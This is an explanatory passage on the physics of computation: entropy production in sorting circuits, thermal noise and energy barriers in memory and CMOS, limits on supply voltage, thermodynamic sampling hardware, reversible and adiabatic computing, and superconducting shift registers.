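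The tree would waste less than the chain if both circuits had to finish by the same deadline and it was short enough. Each step of the chain would have about a hundredth of the time, so by the friction rule its excess per step would be about a hundred times larger.

### Sorting

Sorting is irreversible because many different starting orders lead to the same sorted list. Condon and colleagues study a sorting network that Kenneth Batcher published in 1968. Each comparator in the network takes two positions in a list and swaps their contents if they are out of order. To sort n items, the network uses a number of comparators proportional to n log² n.

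If the items are random bits, the best comparators release heat proportional only to n. The network sorts each half of the list before merging the halves, so the comparators in a merge nearly always receive 0s near one end of each half and 1s near the other. Comparators tuned for these predictable inputs release almost no heat, except those near the boundary between 0s and 1s, which release much more.

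When the items are distinct and in random order, a fixed fraction of the comparators receive their pairs in either order with comparable probability. Entropy production therefore grows as n log² n, faster than the fall in entropy from sorting, which grows as n log n. For 1,024 items, the network has 24,063 comparators, while sorting removes about 8,769 bits of entropy. If the two orders were equally likely at every comparator, each would release the minimum heat for erasing one bit, and 64% of the total heat would be waste.

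Adding gates can reduce the heat a circuit releases. A network by Leighton and Plaxton sorts all but a small fraction of possible input orders, using only about n log n comparators. If it runs before Batcher's network, the comparators in Batcher's network nearly always receive pairs that are already in order, and they release little heat if they are tuned for that case. The total heat falls to an amount proportional to n log n.

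Condon and colleagues also design a sorting circuit with no entropy production, for data in which every order of the same items is equally likely. It uses spare wires and more general gates. The circuit computes the sorted list by reversible steps while keeping the original, then erases the original one bit at a time. How it resets each bit depends on the sorted list and the bits after it in the original. For example, if the sorted list contains three 1s and the later bits include all three, the bit must be 0 and erasing it releases no heat. In total, the circuit releases exactly as much heat as the fall in entropy requires.

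### Finding the best gates

To tune a gate, a designer must know how often each input reaches it, which can be very hard to calculate. Condon and colleagues show this by adding one erasure to the output of an arbitrary circuit with fair random inputs. The best reset releases at least one unit of heat when it erases a 0 if and only if the circuit outputs 1 for at least half of all possible inputs. Deciding whether a circuit has this property is complete for PP, a class of problems at least as hard as NP. Finding a gate whose average heat is within any fixed factor of the optimum is also NP-hard.

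The difficulty largely disappears if a small absolute error is acceptable. The designer can run the circuit on random inputs, count the values that reach the gate and tune the gate to those counts. By Condon and colleagues' formula, about 29,000 runs are enough to bring a one-bit reset within 0.01 units of the optimum with 99% confidence. But these errors add up across a circuit. At 0.01 units each, the 2,046 erasures in the serial AND could waste 20 units, about nine times the chain's minimum, so the gates in a circuit with very low entropy production need far more precise tuning than a single gate on its own.

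## Thermal noise and the energy of a reliable bit

Erasing a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, regardless of how long the memory can hold a value. That time depends on the energy barrier between the bit's two values. Thermal fluctuations almost never flip the bit if the barrier is many times kT, but they flip it constantly if the barrier is only a few kT, which makes the device unusable as a memory. The change is abrupt because the flip rate falls exponentially as the barrier rises.

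### How high the barrier must be

In the two-well memory, molecular knocks drive the ball against the hill f times a second, a number that physicists call the attempt frequency. Each attempt succeeds with a probability of about e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the barrier, so

flip rate = f × e^(−E/kT).

The attempt frequency varies greatly between devices. The glass bead in the 2012 erasure experiment sat behind a barrier of just over 8 kT and would have taken about 3,000 seconds to cross it. Since e^8 is about 3,000, the bead made roughly one attempt per second. A small magnet makes about a billion, which gives these average times before a flip:

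| Barrier | Average time before a flip, at 10^9 attempts per second |
|---|---|
| 10 kT | 22 microseconds |
| 20 kT | half a second |
| 30 kT | 3 hours |
| 40 kT | 7 years |
| 50 kT | 160,000 years |
| 60 kT | 3.6 billion years |

Ten years is 3.2 × 10^8 seconds, or 3.2 × 10^17 attempts at this rate. For a bit to flip once in that time on average, e^(E/kT) must equal 3.2 × 10^17, so the barrier E is 40.3 kT. A memory of 10^11 such bits, about 12 gigabytes, would have about 10^11 flips in ten years. Reducing that to about one requires raising each barrier by kT ln(10^11) = 25.3 kT, to 65.6 kT, which is 1.7 electronvolts, or 2.7 × 10^-19 joules.

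Every extra 2.3 kT of barrier height makes flips ten times rarer, so a designer who already has a 40 kT barrier can make the bit much more reliable by raising the barrier slightly. The same exponential relationship makes memories sensitive to heat. If the 40.3 kT bit warms from 300 K to 100 °C and its barrier stays the same in joules, its average life falls from ten years to about 33 hours.

Logic gates need barriers of similar height. *Switching Energy in CMOS Logic*, a set of lecture slides by Mukhopadhyay and Raychowdhury, estimates that keeping a circuit of 300 million devices to a 0.1% chance of failure requires a barrier of about 25 kT in each device. This estimate covers a single use of the circuit. If every device can fail anew each nanosecond, limiting the whole circuit to about one fault a year requires a barrier of 57.5 kT per device.

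Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues (2003), in *Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling*, model a transistor as two wells, the source and drain, separated by a barrier, the channel. When the barrier is less than about 5 nanometres wide, electrons without enough energy to climb over it can tunnel through, so it has to be higher than thermal noise alone would require. Cooling does not stop tunnelling, so refrigerating such a switch raises the total energy per operation, including the refrigerator's work.

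### Barrier height and heat

Zhirnov and colleagues take a barrier of kT ln 2, where the factor e^(−E/kT) is exactly one half, as the point at which the two states are no longer distinguishable. They identify this barrier height with Landauer's limit, which has the same value but is a different quantity. Landauer's limit is the minimum heat released by erasing a bit behind a barrier of any height, whereas a barrier of kT ln 2 is too low to hold a bit.

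Erasing a bit held by a high barrier does not have to generate much heat. Jun and colleagues erased a bit behind a 13 kT barrier while dissipating only 0.71 kT, because they lowered the barrier gradually before moving the particle. Likewise, a 65 kT barrier leads to 65 kT of heat only in a machine that does not recover the energy. CMOS does not recover it, and Ho and colleagues assume a minimum of between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules per switch, or about 7 to 240 kT, in their estimate of the ceiling on CMOS efficiency.

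The low figures from the erasure experiments leave out the control equipment. Whitelam (2026), in *Evolutionary design of thermodynamic logic gates and their heat emission*, simulated a device that includes its own controller. It has one bit, with a 12 kT barrier, connected to ten other fluctuating units. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best of many randomly altered designs, chose the strengths of the connections. The design with the least total heat erased the bit with a failure rate of 0.17% and released 77 kT, about 110 times the Landauer bound. Another design minimised only the heat from the bit and its connections. That part of the device absorbed 8 kT on average, but the whole device released 2,387 kT, so measuring the bit alone would make this design look more efficient than the first.

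Norton argues that thermal fluctuations force any molecular-scale computer to dissipate a large amount of energy at every step, but the need for a high energy barrier does not by itself establish this.

### Noise on a capacitor

In a chip, a bit is a voltage on a small capacitance C. Electrons in the connected transistors move at random, so the voltage fluctuates. Thermal equilibrium gives the capacitor's energy, ½CV², an average of ½kT, and the typical size of the fluctuation is therefore

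V_noise = √(kT/C).

The circuit's resistance does not appear in the formula. A larger resistance makes the noise stronger at each frequency but confines it to a narrower band, and the two effects cancel.

Noise must supply ½CU² of energy to shift the voltage by U, so the probability of such a shift is roughly e^(−CU²/2kT). For 300 million gates to have only about one fault a year, this energy barrier must be 57.5 kT, which requires U to be 10.7 times the typical noise voltage. The last column of the table gives the result.

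| Capacitance | Typical noise at 300 K | The same in electrons | Swing the gates must tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 femtofarad (10^-15 farads) | 2 mV | 13 | 22 mV |
| 300 attofarads | 3.7 mV | 7 | 40 mV |
| 10 attofarads (10^-17 farads) | 20 mV | 1.3 | 220 mV |

A gate that runs on 0.7 volts can tolerate a swing of at most about 350 millivolts, half its supply. In *Taming non-equilibrium thermal fluctuations in subthreshold CMOS circuits*, Freitas, Massarelli and colleagues (2026) put the capacitances in circuits from the latest manufacturing processes at 300 attofarads or more. At 300 attofarads, the gate's margin is almost nine times what thermal noise requires. At 10 attofarads, most of that excess would be gone, and differences between individual transistors could use up the rest. Lowering the voltage reduces the excess faster than shrinking the capacitor does, because the energy depends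 on the square of the voltage.

### How low the supply voltage can go

Lowering the supply voltage in CMOS saves energy because the heat per switch is proportional to the square of the voltage. Thermal energy limits how far the voltage can be lowered in two ways, the first of which is leakage.

A transistor blocks current by raising an energy barrier of height E between source and drain, but a fraction e^(−E/kT) of the electrons still have enough energy to cross. Changing the gate voltage by V changes the barrier by at most qV, where q is the electron's charge, so the current changes by a factor of at most e^(qV/kT). A tenfold change therefore takes at least (kT/q) × ln 10, or about 60 millivolts at 300 K. Cutting the current by a factor of 100,000 takes about 300 millivolts in an ideal transistor and up to about 450 millivolts in a real one. Transistors in which electrons tunnel from source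 to channel can in principle produce the same change in current with a smaller change in voltage.

Ho and colleagues calculate that a leakage current of 10 nanoamperes in each of the 80 billion transistors of an Nvidia H100 would use 520 watts at 0.65 volts, about the processor's whole power budget. If those transistors turned on at a voltage 60 millivolts lower, the leakage would be ten times larger.

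The other limit concerns whether a circuit can tell 0 from 1 at all. Each gate in a long chain receives a slightly degraded signal and has to restore it. It can do so only if a small change at its input produces a larger change at its output, that is, if its gain exceeds 1. With a gain below 1, the difference between a 0 and a 1 shrinks at every gate until both settle at half the supply voltage. For an inverter made of two ideal matched transistors, the gain at the midpoint is

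e^(eV/2kT) − 1,

where V is now the supply voltage. The gain equals 1 when V = 2 ln 2 × kT/e, or 36 millivolts at 300 K. At this voltage, a transistor that is on carries only four times the current of one that is off.

No useful chip runs near this floor. Mukhopadhyay and Raychowdhury, writing about transistors with gates 45 nanometres long, add up the further requirements:

| Requirement | Supply voltage in units of kT/e | At 300 K |
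|---|---|---|
| A gain of 1 | 1.4 | 36 mV |
| Noise margin greater than kT/e | 3 | 78 mV |
| Reliable operation of a large circuit | 10 | 260 mV |
| Switching in one picosecond | 28 | 720 mV |
| Allowance for imperfect and mismatched transistors | 42 | 1,090 mV |

Only about a quarter of the final voltage is needed for reliability against noise, and most of the rest is needed for speed. A gate must also move enough charge to drive the next one. The smallest inverter in the estimate moves about 800 electrons through 42 times the thermal voltage, which takes about 33,000 kT, and an inverter that drives four others through short wires needs about 220,000 kT. A barrier of 25 to 65 kT would protect the bit from thermal errors, so thermal noise accounts for very little of the energy these gates use.

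Memory cells in low-power devices operate closer to the thermal noise level. In *Fundamental Thermal Limits on Data Retention in Low-Voltage CMOS Latches and SRAM* (2020), Rezaei, Donato and colleagues simulated static memory cells with 7-nanometre transistors and supplies of 160 to 200 millivolts. Flips were too rare to simulate directly. A flip requires the voltage difference that stores the bit to fall to zero, but in a month of continuous simulation it fell from 180 to 118 millivolts at worst. The team therefore divided the fall into small steps, saved the cell's state whenever a run completed a step, and started many new runs from that state.

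At 180 millivolts and 100 °C, a bank of 10,000 memory cells with matched transistors would run for roughly 10^20 seconds before noise flipped a bit, far longer than the age of the universe. When the transistors' threshold voltages differed by 20 millivolts in the worst pattern, that time fell to about ten minutes. Offsetting even a 10-millivolt mismatch required raising the supply voltage by at least 20 millivolts. Van Brandt, Delvenne and Flandre (2024), in *Variability-Aware Noise-Induced Dynamic Instability of Ultra-Low-Voltage SRAM Bitcells*, also find that manufacturing differences cause most of the failures, while noise flips cells that those differences have already weakened. The minimum practical voltage for such a memory therefore depends on its worst cells, and a formula for the average cell underestimates it.

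### Kish's forecast

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip grows exponentially. Laszlo Kish, a physicist at Texas A&M University, warned in *End of Moore's law* (2002) that thermal noise could abruptly break the trend "within 6-8 years, or earlier". Transistors then measured around 100 nanometres. *Noise threatens Moore's Law* (Dumé, 2002) reports that Kish expected trouble at about 40 nanometres and below.

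Smaller transistors have less capacitance and therefore more voltage noise. They also react faster, which gives noise more chances per second to cause an error, so gates need a larger noise margin. Meanwhile, rising clock speeds would produce too much heat unless the supply voltage fell, and lowering the voltage reduces the available margin. Kish calculated the point at which gates would need more margin than they had.

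They did not cross, because the supply voltage stopped falling. Kish (2008), in *Noise-based communication and computing*, explained that the forecast had assumed ever faster clocks, but clocks had stalled at around 3 gigahertz. Chips that switch less often can run at a higher voltage. Leakage gave designers another reason to keep the voltage up. Murphy, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Dissipation-Reliability Tradeoff for Stochastic CMOS Bits in Series*, note that ordinary logic still runs on 0.7 to 1 volt. Manufacturers went on to sell chips of the 22- and 14-nanometre generations. As late as 2020, Rezaei and colleagues wrote that thermal noise was not yet the major cause of errors.

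In a 2008 paper, Kish predicted that higher electric fields inside the transistors would wear them out, perhaps so fast that users would replace processors every year or two. That did not happen either. The noise formula was correct in both cases, and Kish was right that the voltage could not keep falling, but engineers gave up faster clocks instead of smaller transistors.

### What error correction buys and costs

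A machine can repair flips instead of preventing them. Server memories commonly store eight check bits with every 64 bits of data, which is enough to correct any single flip among the 72. Suppose each bit has a probability p = e^(−20), or 2 × 10^-9, of flipping between one check and the next. The code fails only if at least two of the 72 bits flip, which has a probability of about 2,556 p², or 1.1 × 10^-14. Without the code, 64 bits would be equally reliable only if each one flipped with a probability of e^(−36.3). Adding 12.5% more bits therefore improves reliability as much as raising every barrier by 16 kT.

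The checking itself takes energy. Testing one group of 72 bits requires roughly two hundred XOR gates, and Whitelam gives the dissipation of simple CMOS logic as 10^4 to 10^6 kT per operation. One check therefore dissipates millions of kT, far more than the higher barriers would. Current memories use these codes because cosmic rays and defective cells cause errors that no realistic barrier prevents.

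Simple repetition is a poor way to save energy, even without a separate checking circuit. Murphy and colleagues calculated what happens when up to seven CMOS memory cells form a chain in which each cell helps stabilise its neighbours. Longer chains flipped less often, but each additional cell helped less. This pattern suggests that a flip starts at one place and then spreads easily along the chain. Raising the supply voltage worked better, because the logarithm of the average time to a flip grew with the square of the voltage, while the heat grew only in proportion to either the voltage or the number of cells. Chains are useful only where the voltage cannot be raised, as in some medical implants. Kish concluded more generally that when errors are frequent, keeping devices larger takes less energy than shrinking them and correcting the errors.

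Some noise gets past any barrier, so the errors it causes have to be repaired. In *Thermodynamic limits of information storage under persistent noise*, Tanabe (2026) calculated how much information a memory can hold under this kind of noise. Noise flips each bit at a rate λ in either direction, and a repair mechanism can flip it at a rate of at most r. The mechanism has no separate copy of the message, so it must rely on the state of the memory alone.

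Consider first a single bit whose correct value is known. It goes wrong at rate λ and returns at rate λ + r, so in the long run it is wrong for a fraction

q = λ/(2λ + r)

of the time. Tanabe proves that the largest fraction of a big memory that can hold reliable data is 1 − H(q), where H(q) is the Shannon entropy of a bit that is wrong with probability q. If repair is ten times as fast as noise, q is 1/12, and 100 physical bits can hold at most 58 bits of data. If it is a hundred times as fast, they can hold 92.

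Unlike a barrier, repair uses energy for as long as the data last. Faster repair requires less energy. At half a bit of data per physical bit, the minimum energy is 2.6 kT per physical bit in each period 1/λ when repair is ten times as fast as noise, and 1.7 kT when it is a hundred times as fast. The minimum rises without limit as the amount of data approaches the maximum.

Tanabe also tested particular codes and found that keeping data safe continuously is much harder than reading them correctly once. With 16 physical bits, a decoder would be right 98.8% of the time at any one moment, but the memory had only a 5.6% chance of keeping the same decoded message throughout one period 1/λ. With 40 bits the chance was 69%, and for 512 bits Tanabe proves that some code fails with a probability below 10^-18. These mathematical results assume a repair mechanism that can respond to the state of a whole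 block of bits, and they leave out the decoder's energy use, which in present hardware would be by far the largest part of the total.

### Using the noise to compute

Noise is useful in calculations that need random numbers, such as estimating the uncertainty of a prediction or generating images with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Digital computers imitate randomness with circuits of thousands of transistors, and Freitas and colleagues point out that these use about as much energy as circuits that do arithmetic. Thermodynamic computing instead gets its randomness from a physical system that fluctuates by itself.

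The method relies on the fact that a system in contact with a heat bath settles into each state x with a probability proportional to e^(−V(x)/kT), where V(x) is the energy of that state. Engineers can therefore choose the distribution by shaping V, and each reading of the system is a sample from it. If V = ½Kx², for instance, x follows a bell curve with variance kT/K, so averaging x² over many readings and dividing by kT gives 1/K. With many coupled variables, K becomes a matrix, and the measured correlations between their thermal fluctuations give its inverse.

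Normal Computing, a company in New York, built a small machine of this kind. *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (2023), published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, describes a printed circuit board with eight cells, each connected to all the others, that draws samples from Gaussian distributions and does linear algebra. A digital processor can invert an eight-by-eight matrix in about a thousand operations, so a board this size has no practical advantage. According to the paper, larger versions should have an advantage, and running diffusion models would be a further step that requires changes to the hardware.

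Freitas and colleagues at Extropic, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested noisy circuits on a chip made with an advanced commercial process. The circuits are pairs and triples of coupled inverters that run on about 140 millivolts, and control voltages set how strongly their random outputs vary together. The measurements agreed well with the theory, although about 30% of the fluctuation came from defects that trap charge rather than from thermal noise.

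Ordinary capacitor noise would be too weak to influence other transistors. To do that, a signal must vary by about the thermal voltage, 26 millivolts, and a capacitor's own noise is that large only if its capacitance is as small as about 6 attofarads. The inverters amplify the noise because a steady current keeps them out of equilibrium. With a supply voltage six times the thermal voltage, the noise variance is about ten times that of a passive circuit.

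Freitas and colleagues estimate from their fitted model that sampling takes 15 attojoules per sample at about one sample per nanosecond. This is 3,600 times the thermal energy kT, even though the circuit exploits thermal noise. For a digital baseline, *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) reports that an Nvidia A100 processor generates 10^12 random numbers per second at 280 watts, or 280 picojoules each. The ratio is nearly 20 million, but it overstates the noisy circuit's advantage. The digital figure includes the power of a whole processor board, while the 15 attojoules include only the current through the sampling circuit, not the amplifiers that read it or the circuits that set its control voltages.

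Extropic's plans for a complete AI system are less advanced. *Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning* (2026) credits the company with building hardware that is 10,000 times as efficient as a graphics processor at generating black-and-white versions of Fashion-MNIST images, which are tiny pictures of clothing. But Freitas and colleagues describe their architecture for diffusion-like models as a proposal and say they hope to report on building it. The 10,000-fold gain is best read as a projection for a simple task.

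Scaling up is hard because distant parts of the calculation in large image models influence one another, and connecting every pair of 10,000 variables directly would take about 50 million links. *Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning* proposes a hierarchy of shared connections, steered by a small digital circuit. On data from a trained image model, its output closely matched the digital result. The theoretical energy saving is a factor of about ten million compared with a graphics processor, which uses 1 to 10 joules per image.

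Whitelam (2025), in *Generative thermodynamic computing*, went further and proposed a machine that generates images without the digital part. It has 784 units that display an image and 512 hidden units that help to shape it. Training starts by imposing a picture on the display units and letting it degrade into noise. An algorithm then adjusts the connections to maximise the probability of the machine running the same sequence backwards, from noise to picture. Whitelam shows that this also minimises the heat the machine releases as it generates an image.

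Whitelam simulated this on an ordinary computer and built no hardware. After training on three handwritten digits, the simulated machine produced recognisable variations on them, as well as some blends of different digits and some images with light and dark reversed. Whitelam presented the results as a proof of principle and did not compare the image quality or energy use with those of a conventional diffusion model.

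### Energy, time and accuracy

In a thermodynamic computer, as in a slow erasure, the energy dissipated is inversely proportional to the time allowed. Rolandi, Abiuso and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing*, derived a limit that also includes accuracy. They divide a calculation into two stages. The machine first moves from its starting distribution to the one that encodes the answer, and then someone takes readings and averages them. The squared error in the answer is inversely proportional to the reading time.

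If the total time is fixed, spending more of it on one stage leaves less for the other. Rolandi and colleagues prove a lower bound on the product of the dissipated energy, the total time and the fraction of that time not spent on reading. The bound is set by the temperature, the friction and how far apart the two distributions are. If a machine at this bound raises the share of time spent on reading from 50% to 90% without taking longer overall, the typical error falls by about a quarter. The first stage then has only a fifth as much time, so it dissipates five times as much energy. Doubling the total time with the same division halves both the energy and the squared error.

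Reaching the limit requires steering the machine along the most efficient path to the final distribution, but finding that path requires already knowing the answer. Present designs switch on the final energy landscape and wait for the system to settle, which wastes energy. Rolandi and colleagues devised gradual procedures that need no advance knowledge of the answer, and showed that for matrix inversion these come close to the limit. Their calculation leaves out the energy needed to take readings. In a real machine, amplifiers and digital converters would take the readings, and a longer reading stage would increase both accuracy and energy use.

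## Reversible computing

A computer that never erased anything would avoid the Landauer bound, but Landauer rejected the idea in 1961 because records of past operations would soon fill the machine's memory. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?*, he thought it a dead end until Charles Bennett, a younger colleague at IBM, found a way to clear the records without erasing them. Frank notes that the French mathematician Yves Lecerf had anticipated the method. In *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (1973), Bennett showed that the method works for any computation and expected reversible machines to dissipate considerably less than kT per step at useful speeds. Critics dispute that expectation because of thermal fluctuations.

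### Compute, copy and run backwards

Bennett's machine has a working memory, a history and an output memory, and the last two start blank. The machine first runs the program forwards, recording in the history whatever each step would otherwise discard. It then copies the answer to the output memory. Finally it runs the program backwards, using the history to undo each step, until the history is blank again.

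A program that halves a whole number three times and drops the remainders is irreversible, because 12 and 13 both give 6 when halved. To run it reversibly, a machine must record each remainder.

| Step | Working memory | History | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 13 | blank | blank |
| Halve | 6 | 1 | blank |
| Halve | 3 | 1, 0 | blank |
| Halve | 1 | 1, 0, 1 | blank |
| Copy the answer | 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
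| Undo a halving | 3 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Undo a halving | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Undo a halving | 13 | blank | 1 |

To undo a halving, the machine doubles the number, adds the latest remainder and removes that remainder from the history. It finishes with the input, the answer and a blank history. No step in this process, including copying onto blank memory, has a minimum heat output.

Running a computation backwards can clear its history because, as Bennett explains, the history is correlated with the state of the machine that produced it. Its contents therefore count as known bits, and running backwards uses that knowledge. No machine could clear a tape of random data this way.

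### Gates that run in both directions

An ordinary AND gate turns two bits into one, so it cannot run backwards. Tommaso Toffoli and Edward Fredkin extended reversible computing to circuits, and two three-bit gates are named after them. The Toffoli gate flips the third bit if the first two are both 1. The Fredkin gate swaps the second and third bits if the first is 1.

| Input | Toffoli output | Fredkin output |
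|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 000 |
| 001 | 001 | 001 |
| 010 | 010 | 010 |
| 011 | 011 | 011 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 101 | 101 | 110 |
| 110 | 111 | 101 |
| 111 | 110 | 111 |

Every pattern appears exactly once in each output column, so the output always determines the input. Either gate also undoes itself when applied twice.

The Toffoli gate sets its third bit to the AND of the other two if that bit starts at 0, and to their NAND, the opposite of AND, if it starts at 1. NAND gates alone can implement any logic circuit, so Toffoli gates can too, as can Fredkin gates. The Fredkin gate never changes the number of 1s, so it suits hardware that represents each 1 as a particle, where the gate only has to move particles.

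A reversible circuit can find the AND of four bits by using one Toffoli gate for the first pair, another for the second pair and a third to combine the two results on a blank wire. Applying the first two gates again turns the two intermediate results back into zeros, so the circuit uses five gates where an ordinary one would use three.

Frank points out that a real device needs to give different results only for the states that can actually occur, not for every state in the truth table. A device that sets a wire to the AND of two others would merge states if that wire could start with either value. If the design guarantees that the wire starts blank, only four of the eight patterns can occur, and the device keeps them distinct.

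### The price in memory and time

Bennett compares his 1973 method to laying a row of stepping stones across a river and then taking them up again. The method turns a computation of T steps into one of about 2T steps and needs extra memory proportional to T. The memory is the bigger problem, because a processor that performed 10^15 operations per second and recorded one bit for each would fill 125 terabytes per second.

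In 1989 Bennett showed how to save most of this memory by removing some saved copies of the machine's state early and recomputing them later. His method divides the program into segments, and each copy records the state at the end of a segment. The machine creates or removes a copy by running the segment that leads to it, so it can do either only while the copy from the previous segment is still saved.

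Suppose there are eight segments. The machine can lay stones 1 to 8 and then take up 1 to 7, which takes 15 segment runs and eight stones. Alternatively, it can get a stone to position 4 and clear the ones behind it, continue from there to position 8 in the same way, and then go back to remove the stone at 4. If it also treats each half of the crossing like this, it needs only four stones at once but 27 segment runs. For 1,024 segments, Bennett's scheme offers these choices:

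| Saved states held at once | Segment runs | Runs per original segment |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2,047 | 2.0 |
| 63 | 3,969 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 16,807 | 16 |
| 11 | 59,049 | 58 |

Each run also needs its own short history, which roughly doubles the number of steps. In general, if the original program takes T steps and S units of memory, the reversible version can take time proportional to T^(1+ε) and memory proportional to S log T, for any fixed ε > 0. A reversible machine can use memory proportional to only S if it is allowed to take exponentially long.

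Nobody knows whether every program has a reversible version that increases both time and memory by only a constant factor. Condon and colleagues report that the best general methods still increase at least one by more than a constant factor. They also cite a proof that this extra overhead is unavoidable when programs can use a certain oracle, an imaginary device that answers particular questions in one step. The result rules out any proof of constant overhead that would work whichever oracle the programs could use, but it leaves the question open for real computers.

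Many particular calculations can be made reversible with less overhead than an arbitrary program requires. For example, adding one number to another is already reversible if the machine keeps one of the two, because subtracting it from the sum recovers the other.

### Functions that are hard to invert

Bennett's method leaves the input x in memory beside the answer f(x). If different inputs can give the same answer, no reversible process can leave only the answer in memory, because the answer does not determine the input.

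If f gives a different output for every input, the machine can clear x, but only by recomputing it from f(x). It runs a reversible program for the inverse function, which produces a second copy of x, and uses one copy to cancel the other. The time this takes depends on how long it takes to compute the inverse as well as f.

A function's inverse may be far harder to compute than the function itself. Multiplying two large primes is easy, for instance, but finding the primes from their product is believed to be infeasible for ordinary computers when the primes are large enough. Functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert are called one-way. If a fast reversible circuit started with x and blank wires and finished with f(x) and blank wires, running it backwards would turn f(x) into x just as fast, so f would not be one-way.

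The machine must therefore keep x or erase it. Two 1,024-bit primes occupy 2,048 bits, and erasing them bit by bit at 300 K releases at least about 5.9 × 10^-18 joules of heat. All of this heat is wasted, because the product determines the primes, so erasing them hardly lowers the memory's entropy. But the machine releases it only once per calculation, however many steps the calculation takes. If the multiplication is part of a longer program, the machine can instead keep the primes and clear them when it runs the whole program backwards, though they take up memory until then.

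### Charging a capacitor slowly

Logically reversible steps save no energy if the hardware still turns the energy of each bit into heat. A CMOS gate, for example, dissipates ½CV² whenever it abruptly connects a capacitance C to a supply at voltage V.

Adiabatic circuits replace the constant supply with a power-clock, a voltage that rises and falls gradually. If it takes a time t to rise to V, and t is much longer than RC, the charging current is a steady CV/t. A current I through a resistance R gives off heat at a rate I²R, so the loss is

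(CV/t)² × R × t = (RC/t) × CV².

When the power-clock falls again, the charge flows back into it instead of to ground.

To keep this loss small, a transistor must never turn on while there is a voltage across it or turn off while current flows through it. Breaking either rule dissipates energy proportional to CV², however slowly the circuit runs.

To discharge a wire gently, an adiabatic circuit must connect it to a power-clock that starts at the wire's present voltage, which requires another signal that indicates whether the wire holds a 0 or a 1. A logically reversible circuit still has such a signal, but a circuit that has discarded it can only discharge the wire abruptly. In *RENESIS*, which presents a program for converting ordinary circuit designs into adiabatic ones, Thornton (2026) therefore argues that erasing a bit in an adiabatic gate dissipates about CV², not kT ln 2. Thornton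 puts the switching energy of CMOS about six orders of magnitude above the Landauer bound, so reversible logic becomes useful long before engineers approach the bound.

### Leakage, clocks and inductors

Slower is not always better, because transistors leak for as long as the operation lasts. Thornton writes the energy per cycle as

E = (RC/t) × CV² + E_fixed + P × t,

where E_fixed is the loss that slowing down does not remove and P is the leakage power. Suppose RC is one picosecond, CV² is 10^-16 joules and the leakage is 10 nanoamperes at 0.7 volts. If E_fixed is zero, the best ramp lasts 0.12 nanoseconds and loses about a thirtieth as much as ordinary CMOS. A ramp ten times longer would lose five times more than the best one. Better transistors help less than one might expect, since cutting the leakage a hundredfold reduces the smallest possible loss only tenfold.

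Simulated circuits save much less than a factor of thirty. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* finds that an inverter, the simplest gate, uses 5.2 times less energy than its CMOS equivalent at 100 megahertz and one volt, while AND and XOR gates use 3.7 and 3.6 times less. One fixed loss occurs because the transistor that returns the charge stops conducting when the power-clock falls below its threshold voltage, which strands the remaining charge. Transistors with lower thresholds strand less charge but leak more, so they are worthwhile only above roughly 10 to 100 megahertz. Pyrzowski, Łukowski and Todri-Sanial (2026), in *Evaluation of Power-Clock Waveforms for Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic*, find similar savings with the same technology, of up to 3.83 times for single gates and 5.3 times for an adder.

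These comparisons assume that every CMOS gate switches in every cycle. Real CMOS gates often keep their value and then use little energy, whereas these adiabatic gates charge and discharge one of their two output wires every cycle. If the CMOS gates switched in only one cycle out of five, a fivefold saving would fall to nothing.

The power-clock also uses energy. The oscillator in the 16-nanometre simulations draws 1.34 milliwatts at 3 gigahertz with no gates attached, and it can drive about 256 gates on each of its four outputs without much distortion. With that many gates, it uses about 440 attojoules (10^-18 joules) per gate per cycle. The inverter uses about 100 attojoules at its most favourable combination of speed and energy. The two figures come from different operating conditions, but they suggest that the oscillator could use more energy than the logic. The reported savings count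 only the energy the gates draw from the power-clock.

Most power-clocks store the returned energy in an inductor, and every ordinary inductor has resistance. About a dozen research programmes have built adiabatic CMOS chips, many of which worked as intended, but none led to a commercial product. DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, attributes this to the inductors' resistance. For a one-square-centimetre, 100-watt chip converted to run at 1 gigahertz, DeBenedictis calculates that on-chip copper inductors would limit the energy saving to a factor of 6 or 13, depending on their shape, even if nothing else lost energy.

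DeBenedictis proposes superconducting inductors that store energy in the motion of the charge carriers instead of in a magnetic field. One or two layers of them could power the control chips that sit next to quantum computers, which already run cold. An AI processor such as Nvidia's B200 would need hundreds of layers. Nobody has built either version.

### Superconducting registers

The lowest measured losses come from superconducting circuits. *Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's Thermodynamic Limit* (Tolpygo, Golden and Semenov, 2025) describes a ring of 256 Josephson junctions (thin barriers between superconductors) cooled to 4.2 K. Each bit was a vortex carrying one quantum of magnetic flux, and a steady current pushed the vortices round the ring.

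A vortex that passes a junction dissipates an energy equal to the current per junction times the flux quantum, 2.07 × 10^-15 webers. At 4.2 K, kT ln 2 is 4.0 × 10^-23 joules, so the dissipation stays below this bound only if the current is less than about 20 nanoamperes per junction. With ten or more vortices in the ring, currents below this limit kept them moving. The loss per junction stayed below the bound as long as each trip round the ring took at least 0.7 nanoseconds, which allows up to about 1.4 billion trips per second.

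The ring erases no information because each arrangement of vortices leads to exactly one later arrangement. The Landauer bound for the operation is therefore zero, and the result violates no physical law. But the measurement contradicts von Neumann's supposition that every transmission of a bit must dissipate kT ln 2.

Tolpygo and colleagues also tested a ring containing 130 nSQUIDs, which are two-junction loops that act as adjustable double wells and were designed for reversible logic. This ring dissipated at least 16 times the kT ln 2 bound per step, probably because the vortices had to cross unplanned energy barriers between the nSQUIDs and the ordinary sections. The plain circuit, which dissipated less than kT ln 2, can move bits but cannot compute with them.

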